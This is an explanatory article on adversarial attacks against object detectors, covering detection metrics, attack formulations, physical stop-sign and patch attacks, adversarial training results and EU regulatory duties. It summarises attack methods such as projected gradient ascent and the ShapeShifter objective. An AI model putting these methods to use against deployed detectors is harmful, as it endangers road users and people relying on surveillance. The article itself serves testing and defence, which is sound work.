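# Adversarial Robustness Testing of Object Detectors: Why It Is Needed Before Deployment and How to Report the Results

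## How object detectors work and what an attack does to them

An object detector is a machine-learning model that takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class label ("person", "car", "stop sign") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Carmakers use detectors to find pedestrians and traffic signs in camera footage, security firms use them to spot intruders, and manufacturers use them to find faulty parts. Adversarial robustness testing measures how well a detector performs on inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign or adding a faint pattern of noise across the whole picture, whereas ordinary accuracy tests use unaltered photographs.

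Such tests borrow most of their vocabulary from ordinary detection, so the machinery comes first.

### From image to boxes

A street photograph, 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, might show a pedestrian on the left, a car in the middle and a stop sign on the right. The first part of the detector, the backbone, is a neural network that turns the pixels into a coarser grid of numerical features. The detector then considers several candidate boxes at each position in the grid. Faster R-CNN, one of the most studied detectors, starts from nine reference boxes ("anchors") of different sizes and shapes at every position, which makes roughly 20,000 on an image of this size (Ren, He and colleagues, *Faster R-CNN*, 2015). Nearly all of them cover road, sky or wall.

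For each candidate, the network computes corrected coordinates, since an anchor rarely fits an object exactly. It also computes an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object, and a set of class scores, one per label. Designs differ in how they combine these numbers. YOLO, the detector introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), multiplies the class probability by a box confidence that reflects both the chance of an object and how well the box fits it. If a candidate around the pedestrian has a box confidence of 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 for "person", its final score is 0.72. A candidate on empty road might score 0.02.

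Two filters then cut the thousands of candidates to a short list. The first is the confidence threshold, which drops every box that scores below a value set by the system's owner. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.70 as the default for Faster R-CNN. At that setting, the detector keeps our pedestrian's box, which scores 0.72. An attacker who lowers that score by 0.03 removes the pedestrian from the output, although very little has changed inside the network.

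The second filter, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes duplicates, because several candidates usually fit the same pedestrian. NMS keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, discards every other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the best box that remains. It should leave three boxes for the street photograph.

Detectors fall into families by how they produce candidates. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object, then classify and refine them. Ren and colleagues apply NMS to the proposals as well, which leaves about 2,000, and pass at most 300 to the second stage. One-stage detectors predict boxes and classes in a single pass. The original YOLO produced only 98 boxes per image, while SSD (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) starts from default boxes of several shapes and scales. Transformer-based detectors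 began with DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020). DETR makes a fixed number of predictions and is trained so that exactly one matches each real object and the rest return "no object", which makes both anchors and NMS unnecessary. DINO (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a stronger detector of the DETR type, unrelated to the self-supervised vision model of the same name.

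*A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists Faster R-CNN, an older design, as a leading choice for high-accuracy work in driving, medical imaging and video surveillance.

### Counting right and wrong boxes

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes that human annotators have drawn. The measure of agreement is intersection over union:

IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

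Suppose the annotator's box around the pedestrian measures 100 by 200 pixels, and the detector returns a box of the same size, 20 pixels too far right and 20 too low. The shared area is 80 × 180 = 14,400 pixels. Each box covers 20,000 pixels, so together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 14,400 = 25,600. The IoU is 14,400 ÷ 25,600, or about 0.56. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

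A tester must then pick a threshold. At the common choice of 0.5, the box above is a true positive (a box that matches a real object of the right class). At 0.75, the same box is a false positive (a box that matches no real object), and the pedestrian becomes a false negative (a real object that no box matches). A second box on an object that already has one also counts as a false positive, which is one reason NMS matters to the score.

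Two ratios follow from these counts:

- Precision = true positives ÷ all boxes returned
- Recall = true positives ÷ all real objects

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Lowering it makes the detector return more boxes, so recall rises or stays level while precision usually falls. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off for one class. For example, if a small test set contains four pedestrians, the detector might return five "person" boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. After two boxes, recall is 0.5 and precision is 1. After four, both are 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth pedestrian, so precision at full recall counts as zero. The mean precision at recall levels of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.69. Real benchmarks use the same arithmetic with more recall levels.

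Mean average precision (mAP) is usually the mean of the AP values over all classes. Chow and colleagues define it that way, as do Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, who use an IoU threshold of 0.5. But Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, reserve "mAP" for an average over several IoU thresholds and write "AP@" with a number for a single one. Carion and colleagues also average over several thresholds but call the result AP. Stricter thresholds lower the average, so if a reader compares one paper's clean score at 0.5 with another paper's averaged score under attack, part of the difference will come from the metrics rather than the attack.

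### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. The alteration itself is the perturbation. Most methods for finding one reverse the logic of training. During training, developers adjust the model's weights to make its loss, a number that measures error, as small as possible. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. In the formulation that Winter and colleagues give, the attacker tries to

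maximise L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ in Δ

Here x is the clean image, y the true boxes and labels, θ the model's weights, δ the perturbation and Δ the set of changes the attacker may make. Without the limit Δ, an attacker could defeat a detector simply by making the whole image black. Δ usually allows each pixel value to change by at most ε, the perturbation budget, though other distance measures exist. With ε equal to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 120 may change to any value from 112 to 128.

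Chow and colleagues also formulate the problem as a search for the smallest change that produces the wrong output, instead of the most damage possible within a given budget. A detector can look better under one formulation than under the other.

The standard way to solve the first version is projected gradient ascent, which repeats a single step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y; θ)) ]

The gradient ∇ₓ L shows, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and α sets how far each pixel moves. The projection Π returns any pixel outside the permitted range to the edge of that range. To cause a particular wrong output, an attacker replaces y with that output and changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing the gradient exactly requires the weights, so an attacker without them must use a substitute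 model or repeated queries.

For an image classifier, the loss L measures only whether the label is right. A detector's loss usually has three parts. The objectness loss measures errors about whether a box contains an object, the localisation loss measures errors in the box's position and size, and the classification loss measures errors in the label. An attack can target these parts separately or together. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a detector has no separate objectness score, attackers use the class confidence instead. In 2020 experiments, Chow and colleagues produced four quite different kinds of failure from the same basic step by changing only the loss and the output it targets.

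### Several kinds of failure in one image

A detector's output can be wrong in many ways because it is a list of detections, whereas a classifier gives one label per image, which is either right or wrong. The table shows the main outcomes of an attack on the street photograph, with the counts a tester would record.

| Outcome | What the detector returns | True positives | False positives | False negatives |
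|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Person, car, stop sign | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Vanishing | Car, stop sign | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fabrication | Person, car, stop sign, and a bus on empty road | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mislabelling | Person, car, and an "umbrella" where the stop sign stands | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Random error | Stop sign, a "dog" where the pedestrian stands, a bus on empty road, no car | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Slowed inference | Person, car and stop sign among many false boxes, later than usual | 3 | Many | 0 |

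Mislabelling the stop sign as an umbrella produces two errors, a false positive for the umbrella and a false negative for the stop sign. In a random-error attack, the attacker accepts any wrong output, and the error varies from picture to picture. When Chow and colleagues ran one such attack on four photographs, Faster R-CNN returned false objects on three of them and nothing on the fourth, which showed two cats.

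Slowed inference differs from the other effects of an attack because the harm comes from the delay. The attacker floods NMS with boxes for objects that do not exist, and the detector needs extra time to compare them. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so a correct box can still arrive too late. Which attacks are possible depends on the type of detector. DETR, for example, has no NMS step to overload, and YOLO has no region-proposal stage to disrupt.

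Some attacks only move the boxes. If the pedestrian's box in the earlier example moved 40 pixels right and 40 down, instead of 20 and 20, its IoU would fall to 0.32. At a threshold of 0.5, the tester would record a miss even though the label and confidence had not changed.

These differences matter because the standard accuracy score, mAP, does not show most of them. Chow and colleagues attacked YOLOv3, a 2018 version of YOLO, on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 classes. Its mAP was 83.43 per cent on clean images. It fell to 0.32 under a vanishing attack, to 0.25 under a fabrication attack, and to 3.15 and 2.80 under two mislabelling attacks. They do not state the IoU threshold. The four attacks lowered mAP by similar amounts but had different effects on the output. The number of boxes dropped under the vanishing attack, rose steeply under fabrication and stayed about level under mislabelling.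 A vanishing attack could cause a car to not brake for a person, while a fabrication attack could cause it to brake hard for nothing.

mAP can also understate the harm an attack does. Winter and colleagues tested Phantom Sponges, an attack that adds false objects and slows the detector while trying to preserve the real detections. It lowered YOLOv3's mAP at IoU 0.5 by 16.0 per cent of its clean value, against 91.3 per cent for a random-error attack called OSFD. Whether Phantom Sponges is a minor problem depends on how much delay the system can tolerate, and mAP does not measure delay. Researchers therefore often add an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and its definition has to change with the goal.

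### Where the perturbation sits

A whole-image perturbation changes many pixels slightly. In the untargeted attack on YOLOv3 by Chow and colleagues, about 98 per cent of pixels differed from the original, none by more than roughly 8 levels out of 255. An adversarial patch confines the change to one region, typically a rectangle, where the attacker may alter the pixels by any amount. Chow and colleagues describe a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, which would cover less than 0.3 per cent of our street photograph. Patches are usually easy to see, though a passer-by may take one for a sticker or a poster, and the attack does not depend on hiding them.

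The distinction between digital and physical attacks is separate from the one between patches and whole-image noise. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image file or pixel stream before it reaches the detector. In a physical attack, the attacker changes something in the scene, which the camera then captures. The 40-pixel patch is digital because its makers paste it into the image. Other patches are designed to be printed, such as one by Thys and colleagues that hides the person carrying it from the detector.

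Physical attacks are harder than digital ones because light, viewing angle and the object's pose all change, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. Even much milder changes can weaken a digital attack. Winter and colleagues tried an attack called AFOG on DETR, which scores 80.3 per cent mAP at IoU 0.5 on clean images. AFOG computed its perturbations on resized images, and on those mAP fell to 13.23 per cent. When they scaled the images back to their original dimensions, mAP recovered to 66.56 per cent. Many camera systems resize images anyway, so a digital result alone is weak evidence of how a printed version would perform in the street. It still provides some information about the network, and digital tests are far cheaper and easier to repeat.

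Attacks also differ in how many images one perturbation must work on. An image-specific attack computes a new perturbation for every image. A universal attack computes one from a set of training images and applies it to new ones. Universal perturbations generally do less damage per image, as both Nguyen and colleagues and Winter and colleagues observe, but once the attacker has one, he needs no further access to the model and no time to compute another. A physical attacker can't reprint a sticker for each frame of video, so a patch on a stop sign has to work across many frames even if the attacker cares about only that sign.

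## The argument for testing detectors before deployment

An owner who has already measured a detector's mAP on clean images needs a reason to pay for a second round of tests with adversarial examples. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. People or machines act on the detector's output.
2. Accuracy on ordinary test images does not reveal accuracy under attack.
3. Some people have the means and a motive to attack.
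4. Nobody can read off one system's vulnerability from results for another.
5. The result can change a decision, such as whether to retrain the detector, add a sensor, restrict its use or withhold release.

If one of these premises is false for a product, the argument fails for that product. Most of the published dispute is about attackers' means and motives.

### Somebody acts on the output

Driving is the usual example of why detectors need testing before deployment. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), which proposes an alarm for attacks on self-driving cars, notes that the car's controls depend heavily on the detector's output. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, call adversarial examples a huge risk to such vehicles.

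The effect of a wrong box depends on what lies between the detector and the action taken on its output. Many systems include a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame and can fill short gaps in the detections. In the experiments in *Weighted Average Precision*, tracking made attacks harder, but carefully made adversarial examples still succeeded. A person who looks at the picture as well as the alarm can also catch errors.

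A tester should write down the consequences of each kind of failure before choosing an attack. In a warehouse with an intruder alarm, a vanishing attack lets a burglar enter undetected. A fabrication attack sends a guard to check an empty yard, and after enough false alarms the guard may stop responding. If the detector only sorts holiday photographs, neither failure matters much, so there is little reason to test for them.

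### Clean accuracy does not reveal accuracy under attack

The plainest demonstration is from 2020, when Chow and colleagues ran their untargeted (random-error) attack on YOLOv3 with a maximum pixel change of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector's mAP on PASCAL VOC fell from 83.43 to 0.56 per cent, and four other detectors fell to between 0.43 and 2.64 per cent. Faster R-CNN had the lowest clean score of the five, 67.37 per cent, and the highest under attack, although differences between scores this close to zero mean little.

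That attack used each detector's own weights, and the detectors are now old. Winter and colleagues reported a newer comparison in February 2026. They took seven detectors trained on COCO, a large benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, and tested them on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC. The most damaging attack was OSFD, which distorts the features that a network relies on most. They computed OSFD on YOLOv3 and gave the resulting images to all seven detectors. The table shows the results, with relative losses converted into mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

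| Detector | Clean mAP (%) | mAP under OSFD computed on YOLOv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 6.6 |
| FCOS (one-stage, no anchors) | 78.9 | 5.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 7.4 |
| DETR | 80.3 | 8.4 |
| Mask R-CNN (two-stage, transformer backbone) | 86.9 | 12.6 |
| YOLOX (a later YOLO) | 87.5 | 13.7 |
| DINO | 89.6 | 65.1 |

The more accurate detectors in this table tended to keep more of their accuracy under attack, which could be used as evidence against the premise. But nobody could have predicted the gap between YOLOX and DINO from their clean scores, since they are only 2.1 points apart on clean images and more than 51 points apart under attack.

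The table also doesn't show that DINO is safe, because Winter and colleagues computed none of their attacks on DINO itself. When they computed OSFD on Mask R-CNN, which has a Swin transformer backbone like DINO's, DINO's mAP fell 40.2 per cent from its clean value, to about 54. (Their discussion gives 27.3 per cent as the largest loss, but their results table has the higher figure.) An attacker with DINO's weights might do far more damage. DETR lost most of its accuracy to the direct AFOG attack described earlier, at least at the image size the attack used.

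In the same paper's defence experiments, Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 further on clean VOC photographs, and its clean mAP stayed at 75.8. Under EBAD, a mislabelling attack, with ε set to 10, the original version scored 22.0 and the version with further training scored 48.7. A buyer who saw only the clean scores could not choose between them.

### Means: the moving camera

In 2017 there were good reasons to doubt that anyone could carry out such an attack on a real road. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that earlier physical tests used printed images photographed from close by, whereas a car's camera records a sign from many distances and angles.

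They altered 100 photographs of stop signs with three standard methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, these distances correspond to seeing a real sign from a few metres away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65 per cent of the unaltered signs and 29 per cent of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28 and 27 per cent respectively. The extra metre removed the effect of the attack, but the comparison at that distance is weak because YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs.

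Lu and colleagues then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread them. In one run it labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in all the others. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would still detect the stop sign.

However, their attack computed each pattern for a single view of the sign, without optimising it to work from farther away as well. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct a pattern that worked in most viewing conditions, and thought that if not, adversarial examples might be only a curiosity. A few months later, the same group reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that YOLO and Faster R-CNN still recognised signs that another team had designed to fool an image classifier.

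In December 2017, three of the four researchers answered their earlier question in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They computed patterns from frames of 12 videos, each filmed while approaching a stop sign. Two of their three patterns made little difference once printed. With the most extreme one, Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign in 78 of 209 frames. It detected an ordinary sign nearby in 151 of 205 frames, even though that sign was smaller.

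Two teams got much further in 2018 by making distance and angle part of the calculation. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN by searching for the altered sign s′ that minimises

E[ L(Mₜ(b, s′), y′) ] + c · ‖s′ − s‖²

Here s is the ordinary sign, b is a background photograph, and t is a random combination of shift, rotation and change of size. Mₜ(b, s′) is the background with the altered sign s′ pasted in, and y′ is the false label the attacker wants. E averages the loss L over many backgrounds and transformations, so the average becomes small only if the pattern works in most views. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty for any departure from an ordinary sign.

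Chen and colleagues printed three such signs, placed a real stop sign beside them in a car park and drove towards them at 5 to 15 miles an hour. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It recognised the altered signs as stop signs in 1 of 405 frames, 0 of 445 and 0 of 367. A majority vote over frames does not help when the detector is wrong in nearly every frame.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) reports similar success against YOLOv2. Outdoors, the detector failed to detect a stop sign in 72.5 per cent of video frames when the sign was covered by an adversarial poster, and in 63.5 per cent when it had adversarial stickers on it. A majority vote across frames would usually miss the sign too, since it was missed in more than half of them.

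The 2017 objection is still right that an attack on a moving camera has to be visible. When Chen and colleagues doubled c from 0.005 to 0.01 for the pattern that imitates a person, it succeeded in only 2 of 15 indoor photographs, down from 13. They concede that a human would probably notice the patterns on their signs, but would still read the signs correctly. Neither team attacked a working self-driving car. Chen and colleagues ran the detector on video from a phone behind the windscreen, and Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles to future work.

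These attacks also took skill. *Talk Proposal* (2019), by the ShapeShifter team, describes repeated rounds of designing, printing and testing before a pattern worked. But the team has since published its code, so the next attacker can start from it.

### Motive: the cheaper sabotage

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) challenge the whole field to explain why anyone would bother with such signs, even if they work. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens. Designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs down and some junctions that need one never had one.

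The objection is largely right about the stop sign, an example the literature gives more weight than it deserves. It is weaker for other objects. A car can use a map to detect that a sign is missing, but no map shows where the pedestrians are. Obvious sabotage also tends to get repaired, since a fallen sign endangers human drivers too, while an odd-looking sticker may stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable change can give an attacker deniability and more time, but they found no real system where the attacker needs a change that nobody can see.

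A person who wants to walk past a surveillance camera cannot remove himself from the scene as he might remove a sign. He can hide behind a sheet of cardboard, but a guard would notice. Gilmer and colleagues make a related point about face recognition at a guarded entrance, where an attacker would prefer a good disguise, which also works on the guard, to patterned glasses that work only on the machine.

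Their paper also provides the best evidence that people attack machine-learning systems when they can profit from it. Spammers put their advertisements into specially made images to get past text filters. Pirates crop or re-film pay-per-view broadcasts to evade automatic matching. These methods are mostly crude and don't require computing a gradient.

A test that uses only faint computed noise therefore leaves out the most likely attackers. It should also include the bag, the false sign and the T-shirt with a speed limit printed on it, which shops already sell. The owner can reasonably skip the test if nobody gains from a wrong output. That may be true of a camera that checks parts inside a locked factory, but not if a supplier is paid for every part that passes.

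### Results for one detector do not settle the matter for another

A manufacturer needs to test its own detector even if others have already attacked similar ones, because small differences between detectors can greatly change an attack's effect. Chen and colleagues tested 15 photographs of their "person" sign on other detectors trained on COCO. A Faster R-CNN with an Inception-ResNet backbone recognised the stop sign in only one photograph, while a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone recognised it in all 15.

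Even two implementations of the same design can differ in how well they withstand an attack. Winter and colleagues reran the untargeted attack from 2020 on two implementations of YOLOv3. The mAP of the implementation from the original attack software fell from 78.72 to 1.88 per cent, while that of the other fell only from 75.84 to 59.47 per cent.

The case for testing seems weak for one kind of attack, the kind made with full access to a detector's weights. All five detectors that Chow and colleagues attacked this way on VOC ended below 3 per cent. If every undefended detector does this badly, an owner can assume that his own will too, and he would learn little by paying for the test.

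The outcome of an attack is much harder to predict when the attacker lacks the weights, has to print the pattern, or faces an added defence. Most products will face these conditions. Chen and colleagues note that real systems probably do not use an off-the-shelf detector like theirs, and that it remains to be shown whether their kind of attack works on safety-critical systems. Owners can find out whether it works on their own system only by attacking it themselves.

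### The result has to be able to change something

A test is worth running only if some possible result would change what the owner does. The best-studied response to a bad result is adversarial training, which means further training the detector on attacked images with the correct labels. Winter and colleagues did this with YOLOv3, using several attacks and mixtures of them. The table gives some of their results as mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

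| Further training of YOLOv3 | Clean images (%) | Under OSFD (%) | Under EBAD, ε = 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Clean images only | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD images | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| EBAD images, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

Training on OSFD images recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attack but lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. Extra training alone does not explain the gain, because further training on clean images raised the score under OSFD by less than two points. Training on strong EBAD images lowered clean accuracy by 7.1 points and protected less well against OSFD. Training on a mixture of the two gave the best balance, presumably because OSFD disturbs both the boxes and the labels, while EBAD mainly targets the labels.

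Training on a mix of attacked and clean images protected the detector much less than training on attacked images alone. Winter and colleagues also trained YOLOv3 on images from CAA, an attack that exploits which objects tend to appear together. The detector scored 53.0 per cent under OSFD when all the training images were attacked. When only a quarter were, it scored 23.0 per cent and regained about 2 points on clean images.

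The experiments tested this protection only against digital changes to the whole image, so they provide no evidence about patches, stickers or printed signs. Winter and colleagues also consider it an open question whether the protection holds when the weather, lighting or camera changes. They retrained only YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, not the newer designs.

A more serious worry is an attacker who adapts to the defence. After training on OSFD images, YOLOv3 scored 73.9 per cent under the weaker version of CAA and 73.5 on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image alone, so a competent attack should not raise the score. Most likely, the attack images suited the detector's old weights but not its new ones. Somebody with the new weights could compute a fresh attack, so the 69.1 per cent in the table may overstate how well the retrained detector would do against such an attack. There is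 plenty of precedent for this in research on image classifiers, where, according to Gilmer and colleagues, three later papers together showed that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported.

An owner who can't fix the detector can add a second kind of sensor, such as a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and may register a person whom a printed pattern hides from the camera. He can add an alarm like the one in *Weighted Average Precision*, which compares the detections in successive video frames and reports inconsistencies. He can also restrict the product to places where a guard checks the picture, or withhold it from release. It helps to decide before the test which score will lead to which step, because it is too easy to find reasons to ship after seeing a bad score.

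### Should rain and darkness come first?

Another objection is that money should go first to addressing the failures detectors have without any attack, in rain, in the dark and at long range.

In the roadside photographs that Lu and colleagues took during normal driving, YOLO detected only 30 per cent of the unaltered stop signs, because many of them were far away. Gilmer and colleagues mention an experiment in which moving one object around in the background sometimes made a detector stop detecting others. They doubt that making a sign detector robust to tiny perturbations is worthwhile if it then does worse on ordinary signs.

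The figures for adversarial training allow a rough calculation. Training on OSFD images costs 2.3 points on every clean image and gains 62.5 points on every image attacked with OSFD. If a share p of all images is under attack, the gain exceeds the loss when

62.5p > 2.3(1 − p)

or when p is above roughly 3.5 per cent. Few detectors will ever meet attacks that often, so by average accuracy alone most owners should leave the detector as it is and spend the money on night-time images.

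Average accuracy is a poor guide to how a detector will perform under attack, because attackers choose when to make it fail. Bad weather affects images more or less regardless of what they show, but a burglar needs the detector to fail only for the few seconds when he crosses the yard, which are the only seconds that day when the owner needs it to work. The same trick may then work at every other site that uses the same model.

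The calculation also helps decide whether to retrain, which takes more resources than testing. In 2020 the attack by Chow and colleagues took about a second per image on YOLOv3, so a digital test takes little time away from work on failures in rain and darkness. Tests with printed patterns and test drives take significant time from that work. For a product with no plausible attacker, the ordinary failures should come first.

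### Testing once, testing again and publishing

The argument for testing a product once before release requires all five premises to hold for that product. The further recommendations, to repeat the test after every update and to publish the result, each need support beyond those premises.

Retesting after each update is useful only if an update can change a detector's robustness. The YOLOv3 experiment with clean VOC photographs suggests that it can, since ordinary further training changed the score under EBAD without changing the clean score. Robustness improved in that case, but another update could just as well reduce it, and the usual accuracy check would not reveal the loss. Retesting also has no effect unless the maker can delay or reverse an update.

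Repeating every test after every update would be wasteful, since some updates, such as a new on-screen menu, do not affect the detector. After a change to the network, the training data or the image processing, the maker should recompute the digital attacks on the new weights, because old attack images can make a new version look safer than it is. A new camera or a new place of use is a reason to repeat the printed tests. Even a detector that gets no updates needs a new test when somebody publishes a much stronger attack.

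The case for publishing the results depends on whether people outside the company can act on them. A buyer may choose another product, or an insurer may ask for a second sensor. They need figures for this detector, because results for other detectors are a poor substitute. Publication also lets other researchers check the claim, which is how the weaknesses in those 18 defences were found.

The existence of attackers is also a reason for caution in publishing the results, since they can read the report too. A maker can reduce this risk by publishing the scores and test conditions but withholding the weights and any adversarial pattern that works when printed. If the test exposes a serious weakness in a product already in use, the maker should fix the product or restrict its use before publishing.

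## What laws, standards and public test programmes require

As of October 2026, makers mostly decide for themselves whether to test a detector against attacks before release. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 names adversarial examples, but its duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. Carmakers already have to test their vehicles' defences against cyberattack, but the rule leaves them to decide whether a sticker on a road sign counts as one. Neither the Act nor the carmakers' rule sets a pass mark for a detector under attack.

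### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act reserves most of its technical requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The most relevant provision, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers errors and faults, which a backup system may help to contain. Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks. It requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect or respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) could therefore retrain the detector, add a lidar or add an alarm, so a low mAP under attack does not by itself prove a breach.

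Machine-learning researchers usually call resistance to adversarial examples "robustness", so the Act's use of the heading "cybersecurity" can confuse them. The heading also creates legal uncertainty, because Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics" but does not name cybersecurity. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the benchmarks must cover deliberate attacks. The Commission has no deadline for encouraging these benchmarks. Finck (2025), a legal analysis of these provisions, identifies shortcomings in the rules on robustness and cybersecurity and aims to inform future standards and benchmarks.

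In the instructions for use, providers must also state the system's accuracy and the metric they used to measure it. Article 13 of the Act requires them to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they tested as well, but does not specify a metric for either.

The duty to test comes from Article 9. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test high-risk systems before putting them on the market to ensure that they meet the Act's technical requirements, which include Article 15. This most naturally means that providers must test for adversarial examples if these are a relevant risk. They must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but they choose both the metrics and the thresholds.

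### When the duties start, and for which detectors

The original general start date was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties a few days before they were due to begin. There are now two dates, because a system can be high-risk in two ways:

- Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as identifying people remotely by their faces. For these systems the duties start on 2 December 2027.
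- Annex I lists product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under one of these laws, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an independent assessment. For these systems the date is 2 August 2028.

Article 15 applies directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. For products in Section B, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to the separate law for that product. The table shows how this applies to several kinds of detector.

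| Detector | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Face-finding stage of a remote identification system | High-risk under Annex III, from 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a medical device that needs independent assessment | High-risk under Section A, from 2 August 2028 |
| Pedestrian detection in a car | Section B, so Article 15 does not apply directly |
| Camera that stops a robot arm when a person comes near | Section B since July 2026, with matching machinery rules due by 2 August 2028 |
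| Safety component of a civil aircraft | Section B; regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules |
| Camera that checks the finish of factory parts | Usually not a safety component, so not high-risk on that ground |
| Target detection for an army only | Outside the Act |

For cars, the Act instead amends the vehicle laws, as shown by the title of the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the Omnibus, the laws for Section B products such as cars are expected to include, "in due course", requirements that match the Act's. There is a deadline for machinery, but the Omnibus sets none for cars.

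Whether the factory camera is high-risk is less clear than the table suggests. The Omnibus excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of quality control, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. A camera used to find scratches on casings is therefore excluded, while one used to find cracks in a safety-critical part may not be. An ordinary warehouse alarm that detects people without identifying them is probably not high-risk.

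The military exclusion in Article 2 covers systems only to the extent that they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a border police force uses the same detector as the army for ordinary policing, that use is not exempt.

Many older products will also be exempt from the new duties. Suppose a company lawfully sells the first unit of a face-identification system in November 2027. It can keep selling that model after 2 December without meeting Article 15, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus does not settle whether retraining the detector on attacked images would be a significant change. If it is, the exemption gives the maker a reason to leave a weak detector unchanged.

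The Omnibus left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but added a cross-reference to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of products with digital elements. If a high-risk system meets the conditions in that law, regulators must treat it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. Those requirements cover adversarial examples, so a maker may be able to address adversarial examples through the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure.

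### Rules for road vehicles

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, it needs type approval, an official finding that the model meets the technical rules. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) sets the requirements for general safety and for protecting occupants, pedestrians and cyclists. For cybersecurity, the EU relies on UN Regulation 155, which took effect internationally in 2021 and binds manufacturers seeking approval in countries that apply it.

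Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system, a set of procedures for finding and handling risks across a vehicle's life. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must assess the risks, add protections and test whether they work. The approval authority checks this work. The regulation's annex of threats mainly covers servers, communication links, software updates and external connections, through which an intruder could send data or code into the car.

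An attacker who puts a printed pattern on a stop sign never touches the car's electronics, and the camera accurately records the altered sign. The manufacturer has to decide in its risk assessment whether to treat this as a cybersecurity threat. If it does, it still has to choose which attack to test, at what distances, and what miss rate to accept, because Regulation 155 gives no measure for detectors.

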